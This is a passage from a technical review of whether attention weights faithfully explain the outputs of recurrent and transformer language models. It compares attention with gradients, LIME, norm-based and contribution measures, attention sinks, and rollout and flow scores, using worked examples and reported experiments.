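where TVD is the difference between the outputs, KL is a measure of how far apart the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in weights counts. Such models exist. On whole film reviews, one had an F1 of 0.906 against the original's 0.902 and differed from its outputs by only 0.014 on average, with a JSD of 0.405 between the weights. But the trained models could not move their weights as far as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search without changing the output more.

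The remaining test used frozen attention weights from a trained model in a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, the simple network should do well with them.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
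| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights are clearly not arbitrary, and on three of the four tasks the alternative weights are much worse. But the table measures whether the highlighted words are informative in themselves, not whether the LSTM's output depended on them. For example, the alternative weights for whole film reviews supported an F1 of 0.905 inside their own model, as good as the original, presumably because the recurrent network had carried the information to whichever words the model attended to. The frozen-weights test is therefore good evidence that attention can point a reader to relevant words, but much weaker evidence that it explains the output.

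### What a second explanation proves

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most influential argument doesn't depend on these experiments. They write that "existence does not entail exclusivity," meaning that attention offers one explanation of an output, and finding another does not make the first false.

Whether Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply works depends on why the other attention weights give the same output. They are right when the evidence is redundant, as in the note that records both a fever and a temperature of 39.5 °C. Moving the weight from one item to the other does not change the output, and a display that colours only "fever" is true but incomplete. An overseer would still be wrong to conclude that the uncoloured temperature played no part.

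But the output can also stay the same because the recurrent network has made all the word vectors nearly alike. If each vector is a shared part $c$ plus a small part $\delta_j$ of its own, the mixture is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j (c + \delta_j) = c + \sum_j \alpha_j \delta_j$$

Because the weights add up to 1, changing them doesn't affect $c$. If the $\delta_j$ are small enough, the weights barely affect the output, so displaying them can't explain it. In that case the second explanation does refute the first, or at least shows that neither was an explanation. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that attributed attention's failure to explain LSTMs to this similarity between vectors. The results of Serrano and Smith also fit, since the recurrent models they tested kept the same decisions long after they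 had removed the most attended words. Swapping the weights can't by itself distinguish redundant evidence from similar vectors.

The trained alternatives are separate models with their own parameters. They show that a model can be accurate without highlighting any particular words, but not that the original model's attention weights are a misleading guide to that model. Jain and Wallace's swaps are less realistic, but they at least test the model whose weights are in dispute. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their own alternatives should give pause to anyone looking to attention for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

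### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

None of the three papers tested a transformer. Their models were small text classifiers with one or two attention layers on top of other networks, and Serrano and Smith note that multi-head attention could behave differently. In a transformer, attention moves information between words, so researchers can't treat it as an optional last step.

In both critical papers, attention weights were a better guide when the vectors had not been mixed beforehand. A transformer mixes them in every layer, so a reasonable guess is that the weights in its upper layers are worse guides to the original words. Later researchers have tested this by intervening on the attention heads of large language models. The two papers' results apply more directly to some of the older clinical models. RETAIN applies its weights to visit vectors that contain nothing from other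 visits, which makes it more like Jain and Wallace's simple model than like their LSTM.

The importance of attention weights also depends on the task. A 2022 review, *Is Attention Explanation?* by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes work suggesting that attention does little in models that classify a single text, but that changing the weights makes performance much worse in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different attention in those tasks. The weights therefore seem harder to replace in these tasks. But weights can matter as a set and still rank individual words badly. On questions about news articles, Jain and Wallace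 found a τ of only 0.20 between attention and gradients.

### Words that count against the output

Attention weights run from 0 to 1 and can't be negative, so a large weight might mean that a word supported the output or counted against it. A display of the weights gives both the same colour.

Take a classifier that predicts infection from the note "cough, no fever". Suppose that an earlier layer has already added information from "no" to the vector for "fever", so that this vector now lowers the infection score. In the last layer, the model multiplies each word's attention weight by the effect of its vector and adds up the results:

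| Word | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cough" | 0.30 | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| "no" | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| "fever" | 0.60 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The score is 0.3, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of 0.57, so the model predicts infection. The model handled the negation correctly, and "fever" lowered the probability more than any other word. Setting the weight on "fever" to zero and rescaling the others raises the score to 2.25 and the probability to 0.90. But because "fever" has the deepest colour, a doctor would reasonably conclude that the model predicted infection because of a fever that the patient doesn't have.

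The colour of "No" is just as misleading, in the opposite way. The word is almost uncoloured, but deleting it would leave "cough, fever". If the vector for "fever" then had an effect of +2.0, and the two words kept their relative weights, the probability would be 0.91.

Liu and colleagues designed a test for this problem. They removed the token to which an explanation gave the largest weight, ignoring any minus sign, and measured the drop $\Delta C$ in the model's confidence, which is comprehensiveness for that token alone. They counted a violation if the weight was positive but confidence rose without the token, or if the weight was negative but confidence fell. The note above is an example, with $\Delta C = 0.57 - 0.90 = -0.33$. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a blank. Across six tasks, they tested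 attention on top of recurrent and convolutional networks, and two transformers that answer questions about images.

| Explanation | Restaurant and business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of its gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of its gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

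For questions about images, the most attended region counted against the model's answer 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the missing sign. But as the third row shows, multiplying by the size of the gradient, which gives no information about the sign, cut violations by at least as much as adding the sign did. Part of the problem must be that attention often picks the wrong token.

The test counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, and removing a token produces an unnatural input. But it still catches errors that other tests miss. On some of the image models, attention weights had about 40% violations yet did well on sufficiency, one of DeYoung and colleagues' scores. Those scores average over many tokens, so an error about the top one can disappear in the average. Violations also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, so the problem may be worse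 in large transformers.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in the same model

Most of this dispute rests on experiments, and each side can object to the other's choice of models. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead chose a model simple enough to work out on paper. It has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear output. With a single head, the score is $f = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the weight the classification token gives to token $t$, $v_t$ is that token's value vector and $w$ holds the output weights. Its gradient with respect to the token's input vector $e_t$ is

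$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top w + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt d}\,\big(w \cdot (v_t - \bar v)\big)\, W_k^\top q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ is the classification token's query, $d$ is the number of entries in a key and $\bar v$ is the mixture that the head puts out. The first term is the direct effect of changing the token's value vector. The second arises because changing the token also changes its key, and with it everyone's share of the attention.

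To alter a text, LIME replaces random words with a placeholder. For long texts in which every word is different, Lopardo and colleagues prove that a word's LIME coefficient is approximately proportional to

$$w \cdot (\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_0 v_0)$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $v_0$ are the weight and value vector the placeholder would have in the same position.

Attention weight appears in both formulas, so the methods should correlate somewhat. But both formulas also contain $w$ and either the value vectors or the matrix that makes them, which an attention display leaves out. If $w \cdot v_t$ is zero, the token adds nothing to the score however much attention it gets. If it is negative, the token counts against the output, as "fever" did in the example. Lopardo and colleagues show this with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Attention, whether averaged over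 heads or taken at its maximum, ranks "popular" as the most important word, even though the sentence is negative. Of the seven methods they compare, only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input mark "questionable" as negative.

They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insight than attention weights alone. This is hard to dispute for this model, since the weights are only one factor in the calculation, but it doesn't show that gradients and LIME are correct in general. LIME's coefficients depend on the placeholder, and a word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a coefficient near zero. Some common gradient displays use only the length of the gradient, so they also lose the sign. The model also has only one layer, so "no" cannot change the value vector of "fever". Interactions of this kind make deeper models difficult to explain.

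### How reviewers describe the dispute

Bibal and colleagues surveyed the literature in 2022 and found many papers that often didn't cite one another and usually tested one or two tasks of the researchers' own choosing. They report objections to both sides. Some researchers agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter that a model with swapped weights is no longer a trained model. Others found that LIME, gradient-based methods and attention agreed only slightly with one another, which undermines the correlation test that both sides had accepted. If the other methods disagree among themselves, attention's disagreement with one of them proves little. Bibal and colleagues also report that researchers have trained models to produce misleading attention displays. They think attention is more promising as a description of how a model handles grammar in general than as an explanation of a particular decision,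 and they say that how to measure faithfulness is still an open question.

Two reviews from 2026 differ on how far the debate has been resolved. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a resolution in which attention gives a partial but valuable signal that researchers must test by intervening on the model. That position is reasonable, but they overstate the early evidence. They write that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures" in Serrano and Smith's experiments. In the single-removal test, Serrano and Smith reported nearly the opposite. When a less attended item mattered more, the difference was tiny. Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models*, reviewed 191 studies from 2016 to 2025 and still describe "conflicting views"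 on whether attention weights are faithful.

People who build these systems still cite the 2019 reply. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a court case, defends its attention scores over sentences as one of several possible explanations. It then removes the sentences that received the most attention and checks whether the predictions change. This check is much better support than the argument, which shows only that those sentences could be an explanation.

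## Whether attention weight follows influence, word frequency or vector length

The 2019 dispute did not resolve what an attention weight indicates in a transformer. Within one head, the amount each token adds can be calculated directly. Its effect on the model's output many layers later is harder to establish, and experiments have produced conflicting results.

### What each token adds

Once a head has mixed the value vectors $v_j$ by their attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, the model multiplies the mixture by the head's own block of the output matrix, $W_O$. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first and adding afterwards, so the head's output is

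$$o_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = v_j W_O$$

Each token $j$ adds its projected value vector $\tilde v_j$, multiplied by its attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, to the attention output at position $i$. An attention display shows the weight but not the vector. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the product, $\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\|$, instead of the weight, a method they call norm-based analysis.

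Take head A from the earlier three-token example, which updated "fever" with weights of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, and suppose that the projected value vectors have only two entries each:

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Weight × vector | Length of the product | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.14, 0) | 0.14 | −0.52 |
| "the" | 0.10 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
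| "fever" | 0.20 | (2, 0) | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 | 1.48 |

The products add up to (0.26, 0.05). The first token gets 3.5 times as much attention as "fever" but adds a vector about a third as long. Norm-based analysis shows this mismatch, but it doesn't show that the first token's vector points the opposite way from the output. Without that vector, the output would be longer (about 0.40 instead of 0.26).

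The last column does take direction into account. It uses a measure from Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, which projects each token's product onto the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to the output's, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The first token gets the most attention but points almost directly against the output, so its contribution weight is 0.70 × 0.76 × −0.98, or about −0.52. The contribution weights of all the tokens add up to 1, as attention weights do, but a single contribution weight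 can be negative or larger than 1.

(For a whole layer, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare each product with the combined output of all the heads. A head that adds little to the layer then gets small numbers throughout, whereas its attention weights would still add up to 1.)

The contribution weight only compares a token with the output of its own head or layer, so a negative weight doesn't mean that the token counts against the diagnosis. Later layers may use any part of that output. If they used only the second entry of the vector in the example, "the" would supply the entire signal, despite a contribution weight of 0.04.

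How much this matters depends on how much the vectors vary in a real model. In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the lengths in an average head typically ran from 0.78 to 1.22 times the head's mean, a far smaller spread than in the example. In the most variable head, they ran from 0.96 to 12.66. The vectors' directions vary more. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that cosines between value vectors and the layer's output centred on roughly zero, so a random token is about as likely to oppose the output as to support it.

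They also calculated how well each factor predicts the contribution weight. For tokens after the first, attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation, and attention weight and cosine together accounted for 83%. With the first token included, attention weight alone accounted for only 5.5%. These figures describe the geometry of the heads but do not test influence, because the contribution weight is by definition the product of the same factors.

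### Removing tokens by each measure

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran removal tests to find out which measure best identifies the tokens that models depend on. They tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and educational web pages. In every head, they scored each token by the measure's average over all later positions, set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. They then repeated the test with the lowest-scoring tokens. If a measure is good, removing its highest-scoring tokens should do a lot of damage, and removing its lowest-scoring tokens should do little.

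The comparison covered four scores: the attention weight alone, the weight times the vector's length, that product relative to the layer's output, and the absolute value of the full contribution weight. Raw attention did worst, and each added factor improved the ranking, with direction improving it the most. The pattern held when Llama-3.1-8B answered exam-style and yes-or-no questions. When tokens were scored by contribution weight, more of the low-scoring ones could be removed before the model's accuracy fell.

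Cunningham and Muça Cirone exempted attention sinks from removal because sinks carry no meaning. When they lifted this exemption, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse immediately. By the test's own logic, raw attention succeeded here, since it found the tokens the models depended on most. They count it as a failure, which makes sense from an overseer's point of view, because learning that a model depends on its opening marker doesn't help in judging a diagnosis. The test therefore shows only that raw attention did worst at ranking the tokens that carry content.

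Value vectors in the upper layers mix information from many words, so zeroing one is also different from removing a word. The results therefore show which positions the heads rely on, but only indirectly which words.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran a different check on a German-to-English translation model. People had marked which German and English words correspond, and earlier researchers had found that attention weights recover these pairs only noisily. The length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\|$, recovered them with less noise. Part of the noise came from the choice of layer. In one example, as the model read "a" and was about to write "student", the earlier layers focused on the German "ein" and the later ones on "Schüler". Both are sensible, but a display of the earlier layers would show the evidence for "a", the previous word.

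### Common words, rare words and punctuation

A word's frequency is a plausible thing for attention to track, and it would be a nuisance in a display, since how common a word is in English has little to do with a particular patient. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked BERT's vocabulary by how often each word occurs in a reconstruction of its training data. For each token in their Wikipedia passages, they averaged the attention weight and the length of the projected value vector over all heads, and correlated both with the word's rank:

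| Tokens included | Rarity and vector length | Rarity and attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| All except special tokens, full stops and commas | 0.69 | 0.28 |

A positive number means that rarer words score higher. Rarer words have longer vectors, but attention weight barely follows word frequency. BERT plays down common words by giving them shorter vectors.

The exceptions are a few very frequent tokens. In a vocabulary of about 30,000, the full stop and the comma rank second and third by frequency, the separator that BERT places between passages ranks 28th, and the classification token ranks 50th. These tokens received large weights but had short vectors, so they contributed little. Separators that got more attention tended to have shorter vectors, with a correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for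 full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

Once those few tokens are excluded, frequent words get slightly less attention than rare ones (the 0.28 in the table). A display of BERT's weights will exaggerate punctuation and markers but not, on average, common words like "patient" or "was".

An average over 144 heads could hide differences between heads that give common words more attention and heads that give them less. The evidence for such differences is indirect. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) examines two unusually large entries among the 768 in each of BERT's token vectors. The size of these entries correlates with how common the token was in the training data and, on average, with how much attention the token receives from the rest of the text, although some of the correlations with attention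 turn negative in the first and last layers. One would expect this pattern if heads differed in how much attention they gave to common tokens. But frequency and attention can each correlate with the size of these entries without correlating with each other, and Puccetti and colleagues did not measure the correlation between them directly.

Setting the two entries to zero removed the vertical stripes from the attention maps of BERT's tenth layer, which appear where nearly every token attends to the same few tokens. The model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another also fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. A smaller BERT, trained on text in which half the occurrences of common tokens had been replaced with rare ones, developed no entry as critical as those in models trained on less altered text. This suggests that the skewed word frequencies of ordinary language help to produce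 the pattern. However, the smaller model was also less accurate to begin with (76.8% against 79.6%), so poorer training might explain some of the difference.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, show how a head could come to prefer certain words whatever the context. In the first layer of GPT-2, an early language model, the score that decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ splits into two parts:

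$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^\top + b\, x_j^\top$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors (written as rows, after rescaling), and each head has its own $W$ and $b$. The second part doesn't involve $i$, so it raises or lowers the attention that token $j$ gets from every position alike. Since $b$ differs between heads, one head could favour common words and another could avoid them, though the formula doesn't show that any head does so.

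In some heads, the first part picks out tokens that combine with a given token. Given "Jackson", one head scores "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest. On a measure of how well a head's scores identify such tokens, where 0.5 is chance, this head reached 0.88. Another head in the same layer reached 0.29, so it tended to favour tokens that don't combine. Highlighting on "Michael" in an early layer may therefore show the model putting a name together, long before anything resembling a decision.

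### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, such as the first token of a text, are an extreme case of the mismatch between weight and content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. In Llama and other widely used language models, the first token gets the largest weight in up to 98% of heads. BERT has sinks at its special tokens. In image models, sinks form on patches of plain background, and models that take both text and images have both kinds.

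The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. For example, a head that detects negation might be updating one of 100 tokens in a text that contains no negation. If all the scores are 0, every token gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds the average of 100 unrelated value vectors to the token it is updating. If the first token instead always scores 8, its exponential is about 2,981, against 1 for each of the others, so it takes 97% of the weight. If its value vector is also very short, the head adds almost nothing, so the sink effectively turns the head off.

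Measurements fit this account well. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared value vectors in five language models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The sink's vector had a median length 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical vector in the same head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token in Llama-3.1-8B received 71% of the attention on average but made up only 14% of the contribution. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 63% and 24%.

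Although the sink acts as an off switch, its vector still affects the head's output. Mudarisov and colleagues found that this vector points slightly against the others, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that this opposition helps cancel the contribution of irrelevant tokens, whose vectors tend to share a direction and can add up noticeably even when each has a tiny weight. The three-token example shows this if we drop "the". With a weight of 10/11 on the first token and 1/11 on "fever", the weighted vectors cancel exactly and the head adds nothing. With all the weight on the first token, the head would add a vector of length 0.2. The output is therefore shortest when the sink takes most, but not all, of the attention, and the same is true of the heads that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured.

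Shrinking the first token's value vector in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that have attention sinks made the model worse at predicting the text, and shrinking it more made the predictions worse still, so the vector was affecting its predictions.

A display that includes the sink gives most of the colour to a token that carries no evidence. Leaving the sink out and rescaling the other weights, as in the last row of the earlier pooling example, hides something the model's output depends on and magnifies weights that may have had almost no effect. Leaving it out is probably better for a doctor reading the display, but a strongly coloured word may then come from a head that contributed almost nothing to the output.

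Sinks can also make attention maps of images misleading. Fu and colleagues found that the averaged attention of Qwen3-VL-8B often peaked in the top-left corner of a photograph, and sinks may be the reason. On an attention map of an X-ray, a bright patch in a corner would look the same whether it was a sink or the model was using a marker printed there.

### Adding attention to function words

If attention weight carried influence in any simple way, increasing it for useful tokens should have a visible effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this with function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation. They had some reason to think these tokens help language models keep track of context. In Meta's OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions in a long stretch before a word usually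 lowered that word's probability more than replacing equally many random content words. In GPT-2, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered the probability of a prediction 80 tokens later by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words.

They then added a constant to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. At the highest setting, the constant was 2, which multiplies a function word's weight relative to any other token by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The measured rise in attention to function words was much smaller, at 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). The models' behaviour hardly improved:

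| Model | Training-free runs with different random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information in their vectors, and that the attention they receive is largely a by-product. This would explain why inserting a comma can help while increasing attention to an existing one does not. A new comma gives the model another vector in which to gather information, whereas extra attention only makes more use of existing vectors.

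The experiment has serious limits, several of which Dangal and Shakya acknowledge. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back. The lack of benefit matters most at 40 to 90 positions, where sinks might have absorbed the extra attention. Both Llama results rest on two runs. No model had more than 3.5 billion parameters or was trained to follow instructions. The paper reports its effects in percentage points of "degradation", which the methods section defines only as a loss of attention over distance, so it is unclear how directly these figures measure the models' predictions.

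This experiment is also poor evidence that attention lacks influence, because influence means that the output changes, whether for better or worse. Training has already adjusted the model's weights to predict text well, so pushing them all in one direction would be unlikely to help even if every weight mattered a great deal. If the harm to Llama-3.2-3B is real, it is evidence that attention does have influence. The experiment does count against the simpler belief that a token is more useful to the model the more attention it gets.

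Their other test has a similar weakness. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With 80 tokens between the fact and the question, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in Llama-3.2-1B, so the model that kept more of its attention also did better on the test, although Dangal and Shakya present the result as the opposite of what one would expect from attention. Both models improved as the distance grew, from about 36% at 10 tokens, while attention was falling. This is better evidence for their view, but it is uncertain because increasing the distance also moved the four facts further apart.

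### Sixty-seven models that agree

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from averaging a great deal of it. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, calculated how much attention each token receives in total from all heads and all positions in a document:

$$a_j \propto \sum_{\text{heads}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, \|\tilde v_j\|$$

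Marginal attention is the length from norm-based analysis, averaged over the $n$ positions and summed over the heads. The study also tested a raw version without the vector lengths. Its 67 language models came from many developers and ranged from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. The texts were 850 documents of 17 kinds.

The models agreed closely about which parts of a document receive attention. After Maiorca and colleagues removed the effect of position, each model's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the average of the other 66, and at about 0.02 with their average for a different document. Without removing the effect of position, the first correlation was 0.86. Leaving out punctuation and spaces raised the agreement slightly, so punctuation does not explain it. When they followed one model through training, the agreement started near zero and began to rise only once the model predicted text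 better than simple statistics on pairs of tokens could.

They then compared marginal attention with influence in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. For each token in 85 documents, they estimated how strongly the model's output scores at all later positions would respond to a tiny change in the token's input vector. Raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.53 with this sensitivity, and including vector lengths raised it to 0.64. The control with mismatched documents gave 0.02, so the correlation is specific to the text.

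A short derivation shows why the average should be related to influence. In a single layer with fixed attention weights, a change to the vector $x_j$ of token $j$ would be multiplied by $\alpha_{ij} W_V W_O$ in a head's output for token $i$. Multiplying $x_j$ itself by $W_V W_O$ gives $\tilde v_j$, so the size of the effect is $\alpha_{ij}\|\tilde v_j\|$, the term in the average. The calculation leaves out that a changed token also changes the weights, that information travels through many layers, and that the heads' effects may cancel. Maiorca and colleagues checked for cancellation in four trained models. The heads' combined effect was at most 17% smaller than it would be if their effects pointed in unrelated directions, so cancellation between heads seems to be a minor problem.

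A rank correlation of 0.64 means that the two rankings share about 40% of their variation, and at 0.53 they share 28%. For normally distributed data, a rank correlation of 0.53 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.37. Jain and Wallace found about the same τ between attention and gradients on film reviews, and they counted it against attention. The two measurements differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but part of the disagreement is about how high a correlation has to be to count in attention's favor.

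Word frequency explains little of the shared pattern. Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the models' average ranking of words in 550 documents of English prose from five groups of properties: grammatical role, surface features such as length and capital letters, predictability, frequency, and position. All five together reached a correlation of 0.52, while a single model's own attention reached 0.88. Grammatical role was the best single predictor. Frequency ranked below surface features and predictability, and leaving it out made the prediction only slightly worse. This agrees with the weak relationship found in BERT and covers a much wider range of models.

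### From an average to one decision

None of this carries over directly to the display a doctor or moderator would see. Marginal attention describes how much a token matters to everything the model computes about a document. The doctor or moderator wants to know about one output, such as the word "pneumonia" in a report, and its display uses the weights from a single position, often from a few heads.

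Averaging attention over many positions can produce a good correlation with importance even when each position correlates poorly. Suppose the attention from each position equals a token's true importance plus a large random error, and correlates with importance at only 0.1. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 positions raises the correlation to 0.71. These numbers are only an illustration, since real errors are surely not independent and importance itself differs from one output to the next. But for the same reason, attention displays for single decisions could be close to useless even if the correlation for whole documents is 0.64. Maiorca and colleagues did not test single decisions.

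The choice of positions to average over also matters a lot, as Maiorca and colleagues found when they used attention to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and engineers can discard some of them if they know which heads need the most. The researchers cut this store to an eighth of its size in Qwen3-8B and tested the model on tasks with long texts. With everything kept, the model scored 95.4. It scored 91.9 when they divided the reduced space among the heads using attention measured while the model repeated a text back. When they used attention measured while it first read the text, it scored 53.0, so attention during reading was a bad guide to what the model would need afterwards.

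A sensitivity summed over all outputs also doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered a given output, and it can't separate the words that affected a diagnosis from those that only affected the wording of the next sentence.

The agreement between models also limits what attention can reveal about any one of them. Maiorca and colleagues estimated the same kind of sensitivity in four Mamba models, which process text without attention heads. It correlated with the transformers' average attention at 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same documents. So the transformers' average attention predicts the sensitivity of models without attention heads almost as well as it predicts that of a transformer. It mostly reflects which words matter to any person or model predicting the text. An overseer checking for a shortcut needs to know where a model differs from others, and the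 pattern shared by 67 models is the part of its attention least likely to show this.

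## Whether corrected attention scores solve the problem

Raw attention weights are an unreliable guide to any single decision a model makes, but many researchers think the weights contain enough information to compute a more reliable score. Some researchers trace attention back through the layers, and others use experiments to determine which heads to count. Some of the corrected scores predict fairly well how changing the input will affect the model's output. The two best-known corrections mostly fail to predict this, at least in language models that generate text.

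### Tracing attention back to the words

Because the vectors in upper layers already mix many words, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two remedies, attention rollout and attention flow. Both begin by averaging each layer's weights over its heads, which gives a matrix $W_\ell$. A token also keeps much of what its vector already held, so Abnar and Zuidema assign half of the total to the token itself:

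$$A_\ell = \tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, in which every token attends only to itself.

Rollout treats each entry of $A_\ell$ as the share of information that passes from one token to another. It multiplies the shares along each route through the layers and adds the results, which is the same as multiplying the matrices, $A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$. Flow treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, and routes that use the same pipe share its capacity. A token's score is the most that could flow from it to the output position.

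The three-token example shows what happens as layers are stacked. Suppose that in every layer "fever" has the average weights from the earlier pooling table (0.40, 0.10 and 0.50), and "the" gives 0.80 to the first token and 0.20 to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, because tokens in a language model can't attend to later ones.

| Score for "fever" | First token | "the" | "fever" |
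|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in one layer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rollout, 2 layers | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Rollout, 12 layers | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Flow, 2 layers | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Flow, 12 layers | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With 12 layers, rollout assigns 96% of the attention from "fever" to the first token, although "fever" puts at most 40% of its attention there in any one layer. Each layer shifts more of the total to the first token, where it stays because that token has no earlier tokens to attend to.

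Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. (In "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key".) They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effects with each score in the top layer. Raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effects, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. The improvement nearly vanished on a larger model that classified film reviews, where all three scores had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14 with gradients. In both models every token could attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the start of the text in models where tokens can't attend to later ones.

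### A map of word order

The reason for this bias is the number of routes. On its way up through the layers, information from a word can stay at its position or jump to a later one. The word just before the answer needs exactly one jump, which can happen in any layer, so a 28-layer model has 28 such routes. For a word $d$ positions back in a model with $L$ layers, the number is

$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

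which for a word 100 positions back is about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, work out what this does to each score if every link is equally strong. Flow grows in proportion to the distance from the answer, and rollout grows roughly as the 27th power of that distance.

Links in real models are not equally strong, but the number of routes still has the most influence on the scores. Jin and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. In 383 of 384 prompts, attention flow ranked the words they had chosen exactly from earliest to latest. A doctor shown such a map would see the order of the words, and the map would look much the same for any diagnosis. In Llama-3.2-3B the pattern was weaker, but earlier words still tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.67.

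Jin and colleagues' alternative, RIFT, ignores all routes but the best one. It treats each entry $c$ of $A_\ell$ as an electrical conductance, so that a link has resistance $1/c$, and adds up the resistances along a route $P$ from the word to the answer:

$$\text{RIFT} = \frac{1}{\min_P \sum_{c \in P} 1/c}$$

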